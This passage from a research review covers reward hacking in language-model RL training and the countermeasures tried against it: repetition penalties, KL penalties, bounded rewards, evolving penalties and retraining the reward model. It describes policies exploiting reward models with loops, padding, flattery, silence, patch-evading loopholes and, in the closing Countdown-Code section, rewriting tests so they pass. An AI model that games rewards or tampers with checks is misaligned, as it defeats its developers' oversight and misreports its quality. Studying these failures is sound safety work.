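The sampling temperature also helped keep the training stable. Hou and colleagues sampled at a temperature of about 1.2, which makes less likely tokens more common. At 1.0 or below, training often collapsed after a few steps. They suggest that once a policy starts to write nonsense at a low temperature, it seldom samples a coherent response that could help it recover. If those runs also used the penalties, the penalties weren't enough by themselves. The KL penalty probably contributed less to stability, because the developers had deliberately weakened it by slowly updating the reference model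 toward the policy.

*AdaThink-Med* (2025) describes medical reasoning models that adjust the length of their answers. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained this way without a repetition penalty, filled all 1,024 tokens with loops and averaged 13.3 per cent accuracy. With the penalty, it averaged 55.6 per cent accuracy and 64 tokens. Ordinary GRPO without the length adjustment gave 56.7 per cent at 410 tokens, so the penalty restored nearly all the accuracy. Qwen models didn't loop under the same training and needed no penalty, so whether a penalty is necessary can depend on which failures the starting model is prone to.

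*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a reward that encouraged longer reasoning on hard questions. After enough training, the model began to add length by repeating itself. A run with a repetition penalty gave better results and shorter reasoning than a run without one. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens themselves, presumably because a single deduction for the whole response doesn't isolate the part at fault.

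The required strength of that penalty changed during training. When the model answered few questions correctly, the reward favoured length more strongly, repetition increased, and only a stronger penalty could control it. A penalty that works at one stage may therefore be too weak at another, even for the same kind of nonsense.

A penalty can also suppress the nonsense it targets but make answers less accurate. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason concisely, subtracted from each response's reward the share of its tokens that belonged to repeated three-token sequences. A correct answer earned 1, so one with half its tokens in such sequences lost 0.5. Responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by about a further 5, 8 and 9 per cent on three sets of mathematics problems. The paper suggests that the penalty may have been too strong, and proposes a smaller weight and longer sequences.

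One likely reason these penalties held when Branwen's blacklist did not is that they worked alongside a reward for correct answers. Random characters or word salad rarely lead to the right answer to a mathematics problem, so once the penalty has removed the gain from loops, few other kinds of nonsense earn much reward. In Branwen's project, the reward model itself gave nonsense high scores, and it kept doing so for fragments that nobody had listed. The length rewards are an intermediate case, since any meaningless padding could earn them. Better accuracy and shorter reasoning suggest that the models didn't switch to other padding, but neither paper's comparison counts other kinds of nonsense directly.

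### Telling replacement from chance

When a developer penalises one kind of nonsense and the next run ends in another, the penalty may have caused the change, or the next run might have ended differently anyway. *rlhf gpt2* (2025), a student-style write-up of a project that trained GPT-2 with PPO to continue film reviews, illustrates the second possibility. The reward was a classifier's estimate that the text was positive. Two runs with different training settings and no gibberish penalty both began to degenerate after about 60 of 200 rounds.

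One run produced strings like "BAD, Kyle, BAD, Kyle", mixed with words such as "loved" and "nice". The other produced "to good to good one good". Samples from the two runs scored 0.89 and 0.95 out of 1. If the developer had penalised the word "Kyle" between the runs, this would have looked like a clear case of one failure replacing another. But another string of "BAD" and "Kyle" scored only 0.01, and the write-up attributes the collapse to an unstable method of estimating advantages.

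The same doubt applies to Branwen's rounds. The reward model was retrained each time, the KL settings changed, and Branwen sometimes retrained the starting model as well. Any of these changes could have led to a new exploit without the blacklist. Pang and colleagues' translation runs developed different habits with no penalty between them. The evidence for replacement in Branwen's case is that rating down an exploit fixed it. But without a repeat run against the old reward model, we cannot know how often the old exploit would have come back by itself.

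A proper test would start several policies from the same model, train them against the same reward model, and penalise one kind of nonsense in half of the runs. It would count every kind of nonsense in both halves throughout training. *T1*, *AdaThink-Med* and the study of long reasoning vary the penalty, but they measure accuracy and length, not other kinds of nonsense. The 2026 experiment with evolving penalties comes closer to the question because it deals with new failures as they arise.

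The published cases also can't show how common replacement is, because developers have a reason to write about a collapse that puzzled them and researchers have a reason to mention a penalty that worked, while uneventful runs go unreported. A single case can still refute a sweeping claim. Branwen's 23 rounds refute the idea that labelling each exploit as it appears will soon produce a sound reward model, and Hou and colleagues' 160 steps refute the idea that a fixed penalty always fails.

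## General restraints: KL penalties and bounded rewards

Besides penalising particular kinds of nonsense, developers can restrain the policy without targeting a specific failure. A KL penalty discourages any drift from the reference model, and bounding the reward limits how much any single output can receive.

### What a rare output costs

Suppose the reference model writes a certain output with probability q, and training raises that probability to α while everything else keeps its proportions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, calculate that the KL divergence is then about

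α · log(α/q)

as long as α is small but much larger than q. If the policy writes nothing else, the divergence is exactly log(1/q).

A KL penalty covers most gibberish at once, including kinds that nobody has seen yet, because it penalises any text that the reference model makes very improbable. For example, if the reference model gives each letter in a string of 100 random letters a probability of 1 in 10,000, a policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of 921 nats. A policy that drew new random letters every time would still have a divergence of about 595 nats. At a β of 0.03, the lower of the values that Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries, the penalty for this second policy is about 18 points of reward, on a scale where the rewards of the original outputs have a standard deviation of 1.

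Kwa and colleagues searched for strings that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would overrate. The best string they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat, the reference model. A policy that wrote it 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in average reward. The KL penalty outweighs that gain unless its coefficient, β, is below about 0.002. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting, so the penalty in some current runs would be too weak to offset the gain, though PPO would almost certainly never sample the string.

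Loops incur a much smaller KL penalty than random letters. In the earlier example of a policy that repeats "love", the reference model gave the first three words probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.5, and every later one 0.95. The KL term is 11.5 nats for 20 repetitions and only 15.6 for 100. At a β of 0.03, 100 repetitions reduce the reward by less than half a point. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that repetition persisted under a large KL penalty.

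### How true quality changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before a rising proxy reward stops meaning better output. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 comparisons and used most of those comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies with PPO against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

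The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, this curve fitted the results well:

gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Larger reward models have a smaller b, so their gold scores start to fall at a higher KL divergence. According to the formula, the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level when d is e times as large. The improvement is therefore gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

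Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty, then tested several coefficients. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold scores. A larger coefficient only made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have. The researchers warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to other training settings.

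A stronger penalty can still help in a run of fixed length. When Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, the proxy reward fell, but a judging model preferred the policy's answers more often. The two findings are compatible because a policy that moves less is more likely to end the run near its peak. But if the penalty only slows the policy along the same path, it does little to help the policy find a better one. Branwen's music runs still collapsed under a stronger KL penalty, but later.

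The gold model is itself a reward model, so it could give high scores to some of the same nonsense as the proxies, and that nonsense would then count as an improvement in the experiment. KL divergence is also unreliable for comparing methods. Picking the best of 60,000 samples from the original model gives a divergence of only about 10 nats, while PPO needs far more for a similar gain. Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

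### Reward errors with heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Their result applies when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. They construct a policy that barely changes the probabilities of nearly all outputs but makes a few extremely overrated ones slightly more common.

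Suppose the policy produces outputs with a reward above some threshold t with probability 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to its average reward, whatever t is. The KL cost depends on how rare such outputs were in the reference model:

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL cost if the original chance was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if it was exp(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
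| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

The heavy tail lets the policy gain the extra reward with almost no KL divergence. A larger β doesn't help, since it multiplies a divergence that is already close to zero. Almost every output still comes from the reference model, so true quality is no better than before training. Developers who read a few hundred samples would probably find no gibberish and see only that the model had learned nothing useful.

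The proof shows that such policies exist, but PPO may never find them. In the example, the reference model produces an output above the threshold of 1,000 once in a billion samples.

The reward models tested by Kwa and colleagues also seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored random token sequences with two open models, and 16,000 texts written by Llama with one of them. Most of the score distributions were approximately normal, though this was less clear for Starling's scores on random sequences. Their search for overrated strings also found no extreme rewards, but it covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

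Light tails are not enough to make the KL penalty safe. The authors' guarantee of good outcomes also requires the reward model's errors to be independent of true quality, and they think real errors probably are not. If large errors occur mainly on mediocre text, the highest scores go to mediocre text that the reward model greatly overrates. Overrated gibberish is an extreme case, because almost all of its high score is error.

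### Staying close to the reference model and still behaving badly

The reference model only imitates the people whose text it learned from. If people never do something that the reference model does 1 per cent of the time, a policy that also does it 1 per cent of the time has zero KL divergence from the reference model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) builds a theoretical argument on this gap. An ideal predictor can't rule out much in a situation unlike any in its data, so it must assign some probability to every behaviour that a short program could describe. A policy can amplify one of those behaviours while incurring a KL penalty that depends mainly on how simple the behaviour and the situation are. This penalty grows only extremely slowly with more training data.

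They tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines. Mixtral also served as the reference model. After each student line, a classifier gave a reward between 0 and 1 for positive sentiment. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. At low settings, the policy found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, while higher settings prevented it from learning. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained it with PPO.

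With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and the empty lines left room for many more rewards. The first few silences used up most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself would have predicted another silence, so continuing added almost nothing to the KL divergence, as with "love". With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the reference model's conversations over the 20-nat policy's 89 per cent of the time, and over the 10-nat policy's 85 per cent of the time.

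A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. They also found that in longer conversations the share of empty lines stayed the same or rose, even though the average KL per token was lower. Developers should therefore watch the total KL divergence, because the average per token can be small even when the total is large.

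The experiment used one task and six successful runs, and the silent teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous. But it shows that a KL limit can let through an output with no content, which most gibberish detectors would also miss. Cohen and colleagues propose a reference model that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates would give, and that asks for help when these probabilities add up to too little, but nobody yet has a practical way to compute it.

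### How recent training runs use the KL penalty

Many developers dropped the KL penalty when they moved from learned rewards to checkable answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for mathematics, justifies this by saying that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. DAPO's reward came from a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, also removed the penalty and reports that this caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5 and of the Kimi models from K2 to K3 also train without one.

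Other developers adjust the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run that kept the penalty but periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did the same in long training runs, because the KL term had begun to dominate and the policy had almost stopped changing.

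Replacing the reference model with the current policy during training removes the limit on total drift. If training reached its optimum before each replacement, two rounds at a given β would produce the same policy as one round at half that β, and ten rounds would produce the same policy as one round at a tenth of it. Replacing the reference model after gibberish has appeared is worse, because the KL penalty then pulls the policy back towards the gibberish.

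Tests of the KL penalty give mixed results. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that it made no noticeable difference to training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse, although that term measured drift from the policy that had generated the batch, not from a fixed reference model. Lambert reports that in training TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe left it out.

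Some of the disagreement may come from how programs implement the penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β at 0.1 and several versions of the KL term. Versions with unbiased gradients always did better than one whose gradient is biased because it adds its estimate of the divergence only to the loss. Two runs with the same β may therefore be restrained quite differently.

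According to Lambert, attention in 2026 has moved to limiting drift from the policy that sampled the data, because long tool-use sessions make that mismatch the more urgent cause of instability. Such limits keep individual updates reliable but, like PPO's clipping, don't keep the policy near its starting point. Without a KL penalty, the best policy writes only the highest-scoring outputs. That matters little if only correct answers score highly, but it matters a lot with a learned reward. Lambert still calls the KL penalty the main tool against over-optimisation in RLHF in *Lecture 9*.

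### From gibberish to fluent failures

A KL penalty gives much less protection against bad answers in good English than against gibberish. If the reference model writes an answer of twice the usual length one time in 20, a policy that always does so diverges from it by only about 3 nats, well below the target of 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful stories.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this in three settings: long answers to general questions, technical answers from Stack Exchange, and conversations with an assistant. PPO made the answers longer in all three. The researchers then compared answers of similar length from before and after training, and found that reward gains at a given length made up only 2 per cent of the total gain for general questions, 27 per cent for conversations and 53 per cent for technical answers. The rest came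 from longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. In 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons, a simulated panel of judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's, about as often as with the real reward model. Without a KL penalty, the figures fell to between 51 and 58 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocked repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target with more descriptive text. If so, the penalty discouraged gibberish but left the preference for length intact.

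They tried several ways to stop the growth. The table gives the average length in tokens, with the share of comparisons won against standard PPO in brackets:

| Training | General questions | Technical answers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| KL coefficient three times as large | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
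| Penalty on length | Reward did not rise | Reward did not rise | 72 (44%) |
| Long outputs left out of updates | 127 (48%) | Reward did not rise | Reward did not rise |
| Rewards rescaled by running mean and spread | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Reward model trained on length-balanced comparisons | No result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |

No method worked in all three settings. The larger KL coefficient nearly halved the length of answers to general questions but had almost no effect in the other two settings. Balancing the comparisons gave the best single result. Its technical answers were shorter than the original model's, and the judges preferred them to those of standard PPO. For general questions, though, the balanced reward model was only 52.6 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing. The judges were language models that may also favour longer answers, so their preference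 percentages are less reliable than the token counts.

Later work has not found a general solution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but over-optimisation continued and may have got worse. Fu and colleagues tested ODIN, which trains separate scores for length and quality and uses only the quality score. In their PPO run, ODIN produced the longest answers of any method, averaging 3,672 on the benchmark's length measure against 899 for the original model, and won no comparisons.

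Fluent text can fail in ways other than being too long. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised and agreed with nearly anything users said, then withdrew it three days later. Lambert attributes this behaviour to a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other rewards during training. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a policy was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It described beaches, hotels and water sports at length, in prose that a gibberish detector would not flag, but compared no prices in the passage they reproduce.

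### Preference as Reward

A bounded reward reduces the incentive to pursue extreme scores in the first place. Fu and colleagues' version, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each output with one that the reference model wrote for the same prompt:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

Here r is the reward model's score for the policy's output, and r_ref is its score for the reference output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the sigmoid of r − r_ref is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's output. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so r − r_ref is usually near zero at first, where the sigmoid is steepest.

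The curve then flattens. Raising the lead over the reference output from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.007. With the raw score, the second increase would add 5. An output with an extremely high score therefore earns little more reward than one that is clearly better than the reference. The limit also makes the reward easier for PPO's value function to predict, which keeps the advantages from varying widely.

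Fu and colleagues found evidence that the highest scores deserve less weight. The preference probability tracked a judging model's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Above that, higher scores were a poor guide to quality.

They trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, with PPO on a public preference dataset. After one pass through the data, a judge compared each policy with the model from before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length:

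| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no PPO | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped around its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score produced strings of technical and aerospace words that made little sense. Clipping also bounds the reward, yet it failed completely. One likely reason is that its limits rose with the policy's average score, so the policy could still increase its reward by raising its scores. In a second pass through the data, the win rates for weight averaging and rescaling declined, while PAR's stayed fairly stable.

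PAR's benefit varied in further tests on another dataset. Ordinary PPO collapsed with Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, and PAR prevented this, but Qwen3-4B was stable without it. PAR did less for GRPO. With Llama, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 under the raw score, and with PAR it ended at only 0.62. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of PAR's benefit comes from stabilising the value function, which GRPO doesn't have. GRPO's scaling may also undo the sigmoid's flattening of the rewards. If half the outputs in a group lead by 5 points and half by 10, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1 and +1 whether or not the sigmoid has shrunk the gap.

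PAR also did little to improve the best policy reached during a run. Its main benefit was to keep the policy good for longer, so developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### What a cap changes in the three-class example

The earlier example had three classes of nonsense, A, B and C, each with a reward of 6, while sensible text had a reward of 1. With β at 0.5, the best policy wrote nonsense 96 per cent of the time. If the developers cap every reward at 2, the ratio of each class of nonsense to sensible text becomes 7.4 times what it was in the reference model, instead of 22,000 times. Nonsense then falls to 0.8 per cent of the output without any detector.

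The cap also nearly removes the replacement effect. Penalising A raised B to 64 per cent of the output without the cap, but leaves B at 0.07 per cent with it.

These results depend heavily on β. The table gives the total share of nonsense in the best policy's output, and for PAR it assumes that the reference output is sensible text with a score of 1:

| β | Raw reward | Capped at 2 | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
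| 0.5 | 96% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 13% |
| 0.005 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A bounded reward still ranks the nonsense above sensible text, and if β is small enough, even a slight difference in reward makes the optimal policy produce the nonsense almost every time. The last row uses the coefficient from Fu and colleagues' comparison on Gemma2-2B. If their reward model overrated some nonsense this badly, PAR would not have kept the optimal policy from producing it. PAR probably works in practice mainly because it slows the approach to that optimum, which fits their finding that it gives developers a longer period in which to stop training.

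A cap also discards information about good text. If a good answer deserves 2 and an excellent one 4, a cap at 2 gives both the same reward. PAR would still reward the excellent answer more, with 0.95 against 0.73 if the reference output scores 1, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw scores. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

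Bounding the reward makes it easier to choose the size of a hand-written penalty. With PAR, every reward lies between 0 and 1, so subtracting 1 from a flagged output's reward is enough to put it at or below that of every unflagged output, before the KL penalty. Developers have to apply the bound before they subtract the hand-written penalty. If they subtract 3 from a score of 6 and then cap the result at 2, the flagged output gets a reward of 2, the same as it would without the penalty.

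## Updating penalties during training, and when penalties hold

A KL penalty or a bounded reward slows the policy's drift in any direction. Developers can also add a penalty for each exploit as it appears. Branwen did something like this by hand, adding labels between runs, but never caught up with the exploits. A language model can now do this much faster by reading the policy's outputs and writing new penalties while training continues.

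### Penalties written during the run

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October 2026, tests a method of this kind, called Dynalize, on two tasks. In the first, the policy writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model is trained on psychologists' preferences. In the second, the policy writes a short story, and the reward model is trained on people's preferences between stories.

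The policy, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps, generating 16 outputs for each of 32 prompts at every step. The researchers used a form of GRPO, not PPO, and left out the usual division by the standard deviation.

The penalties changed as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer read 32 outputs from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts. It also saw their reward model scores and the penalties already in force.
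2. It looked for faults in outputs that had scored above their group's average, since training already discouraged the others. It could write a new penalty, a description of one or two sentences, if the fault appeared in outputs for at least two prompts.
3. A second check discarded any proposal that an existing penalty already covered. At most one new penalty took effect each time.
4. A smaller language model, the judge, checked every output in every batch against all the active penalties.
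5. The program retired a penalty when none of the sampled outputs in a step triggered it.

The reward at step t was

r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ Σ h_j(x,y)

where r(x,y) is the reward model's score, h_j is 1 if the judge finds fault j in the output and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum covers the penalties active at that step. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a reply with three faults lost 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 corresponds to a 62 per cent chance that a person would prefer the output. One penalty can therefore cancel only a slight preference, while four can cancel a lead that corresponds to 88 per cent.

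The proposer's main advantage over most detectors is that it reads many outputs together. A counsellor who begins a reply with "Okay" has done nothing wrong, so a check on single replies would not flag it. But when the researchers trained on the reward model alone, the share of replies beginning this way grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty covering this opening took effect.

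The stories that nearly all contained "galactic" are a similar case, also from training on the reward model alone. None of the penalties the proposer wrote for stories mentions the word. The closest, from step 40, penalises raising the stakes to a cosmic scale when the prompt doesn't call for it.

The proposer can react only to exploits that have already begun to spread. If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of outputs, and the proposer recognises every instance, the chance of seeing it for two different prompts in a sample of 32 is only about 4 per cent. If the fault occurs in 10 per cent of outputs, the chance is 84 per cent. Dynalize should therefore catch most exploits before they dominate the outputs. A penalty has no effect once every output in a group triggers it, but when 60 per cent of replies begin with "Okay", a typical group of 16 still has six or seven that don't.

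#### Results

The researchers measured true quality with two outside benchmarks. MindEval has the policy counsel a simulated patient, and a judging model rates the conversation from 1 to 6. EQ-Bench has a judging model score stories, and the results run from 0 to 100. The table gives each run's best result and its average over steps 150 to 200:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late average | Stories, best | Stories, late average |
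|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize's average late in training was higher than the best result from the reward model alone, so stopping the ordinary run at the right moment would not have done as well. Quality was still slipping a little with Dynalize at the end of training, though much more slowly than in ordinary training. By the final step it had fallen to 3.80 in counselling and 60.5 in stories.

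The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties and judged the results, so it might have favoured a policy trained with its own penalties. Two other models rated the same counselling conversations and put Dynalize ahead by 0.46 and 0.64 late in training, compared with 0.45 for GLM 5.2. This agreement makes simple favouritism an unlikely explanation for Dynalize's lead, although all the judges were language models and the comparison rests on one run of each kind.

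#### The penalties themselves

The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling, covering faults such as asking several questions at once, telling patients what they have realised before they say it themselves, and offering a menu of options. The most common exploits became much rarer but persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed until the end of training. Several rarer exploits disappeared within a few steps. On new conversations, replies from the policy trained on the reward model alone each matched more than four of the 20 descriptions, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with Dynalize.

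New penalties were still being added when training stopped. Six of the 20 took effect after step 150, the last at step 187. Many of them resemble earlier ones. Five concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for, such as how a technique affects the nervous system. The policy may have switched to close variants of behaviour the judge had started to flag, or the proposer may have described the same behaviour five times despite the check for duplicates. The descriptions alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

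Removing penalties is also risky. In the story run, a penalty for excessive length took effect at step 25 and a revised version at step 45, so the problem had either returned or never fully gone away.

Nearly all of these exploits are patterns in fluent prose, not gibberish. The exception is garbled fragments, such as stray Chinese characters in an English sentence, which a penalty from step 15 of the story run targeted. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a policy keeps finding new ways to exploit a reward model, but only indirect evidence about whether one kind of gibberish replaces another.

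### Correcting the reward model instead

If the trouble comes from the reward model's errors, developers could retrain it on the exploits they have found. The Dynalize researchers tried this in counselling. They paired replies that triggered no penalties and had scored in the top quarter on the original reward model with replies to the same prompts that triggered at least one penalty. They added about 15,000 of these corrective pairs to the original 30,000 or so, trained a new reward model and started again.

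Reward hacking returned, and MindEval scores rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Accuracy on the reward model's test set hardly changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so the usual test did not show what the new model would reward.

When the researchers ran Dynalize against the new reward model, the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. Some resemble earlier penalties, and "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both lists. Others are new, including one that is almost the reverse of an earlier fault and targets replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", that end a conversation without warmth. Many of the original penalties were for padding, so the corrective pairs may have taught the new reward model to overrate brevity.

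This correction failed in the test, but others might work. The preferred replies had to score well on the original reward model, so the new pairs may have reinforced any of that model's errors that the 20 penalties didn't cover. No psychologist compared the new replies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a more thorough form of retraining and had better results. They used PPO to train a policy with 410 million parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. After each round, they used the gold model to compare new outputs from the latest policy, then trained a new proxy reward model on the results. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

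The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth regardless of what the researchers tried.

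One of the two choices that made the biggest difference was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far. This worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample, and Wolf and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger amount of data. Keeping the old exploits in the training set may also help, by making the new reward model less likely to stop penalising them.

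The policy was also restarted from the original model in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round had trouble recovering once they had over-optimised, even though the reward model had improved. This fits the earlier analysis of penalties added late in training.

The difference from the Dynalize test probably comes from the labels. The gold model scored whatever the new policy wrote, including faults nobody had named, and its scores were correct by definition. Real labellers are slower and make mistakes. The experiment also measured only average quality, so the remaining over-optimisation could have been the same few exploits getting weaker or a succession of new ones.

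A more targeted correction acts on the features that the reward responds to. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct a policy's reward from the differences between its outputs and those of the original model. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split that network's internal activity into thousands of features, and found the ones that were unusually active on known examples of reward hacking. Subtracting those features' contribution from the reward during further training cut the gap between proxy and gold scores from 1.86 to 0.41. A stronger KL penalty left it at 1.42 and a length penalty at 1.32.

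The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit to search for the features responsible. It may generalise better than a rule about wording, since one feature can be active on many different texts. But Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the need for examples limits its use against unanticipated exploits.

### Starting with all the patches in place

If Dynalize's penalties work, collecting them in one run and applying them all from the first step of the next might work better. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, tested something close to this with a reward from a judging model and a written rubric. Every five steps, a separate model could revise the whole reward system, including its criteria, how it turned them into scores and how it combined the scores.

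Before adopting a revision, the program scored the same recent outputs with both the old and the revised system. It kept the old system unless the revision corrected the fault without distorting the rewards for sound outputs. An audit at the end of training found signs of reward hacking in 6.5 per cent of the policy's writing, compared with 13.8 per cent after training with a fixed rubric and 7.7 per cent before any training.

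Li and colleagues then trained a new policy with the final reward system, keeping that system fixed throughout. This policy scored 60.6 on a role-play benchmark, no better than the original model's 60.9. The policy trained with the evolving system had scored 65.7.

One likely reason is that the final system had adapted to the outputs of a policy late in training. It might give all of an untrained policy's outputs similar scores, or penalise faults the new policy would never have developed and miss the ones it did. The result suggests that a long list of patches from one run may not suit the next, but the test involved much more than penalties, so it doesn't rule out starting with a simple check for repetition.

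Several other projects revise their rewards during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research assistant trained with rubrics that change as the policy does, because fixed ones don't adapt to new behaviour. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, these changes include negative rules for exploits that emerge during training. In *AMARIS* (2026), the model that edits the rubric is told to check whether an exploit has appeared before and, if so, to penalise it more heavily than last time.

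### Patches that block the wording

A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily help if it doesn't address the reason the exploit works. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied this with 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. The policy read a set of rules and wrote a plan, and a simulator scored the outcome. When a plan exploited a loophole, a program added a patch against it to the rules. From then on, any plan that broke the patch got zero reward.

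In five of the simulations, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores came early, but new exploits accumulated throughout. Many later plans used the same mechanism as a patched plan, but were worded to comply with the patch. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches restricted how a plan could be described and left the mechanism available.

They also varied the weight on the negative terms in the simulator's scoring, from zero to 20 times the normal value. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful exploit but had little effect on how many of the known loopholes the policy eventually found. Changes to the training method, such as a KL penalty or a lower sampling temperature, did not stop the exploits either. The most effective change, a temperature of 0.3, reduced the share of known loopholes found from 70 to 57 per cent in three of the simulations.

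This set-up made it unusually easy for a new failure to replace a suppressed one. The policy could read every patch, whereas a policy in ordinary training learns about a penalty only through its reward. The reward also included a bonus for beating the best score so far, which encouraged new strategies. A language model simulated the outcomes, and the researchers present the results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of what would happen outside the simulation.

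A blacklist of gibberish can fail in the same way, because a rule against repeating "love" doesn't stop the reward model from scoring cheerful words too highly. Fixing the cause would require changing the score for cheerful words, whatever their order or form.

### A fixed penalty with an exact check

Some penalties work without being updated. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example. It introduces a task in which every instance of cheating can be counted. The policy gets a list of numbers and must combine them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its answer into one file, and a second file contains the test. Because the policy can edit both files, it can also pass by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always succeeds.

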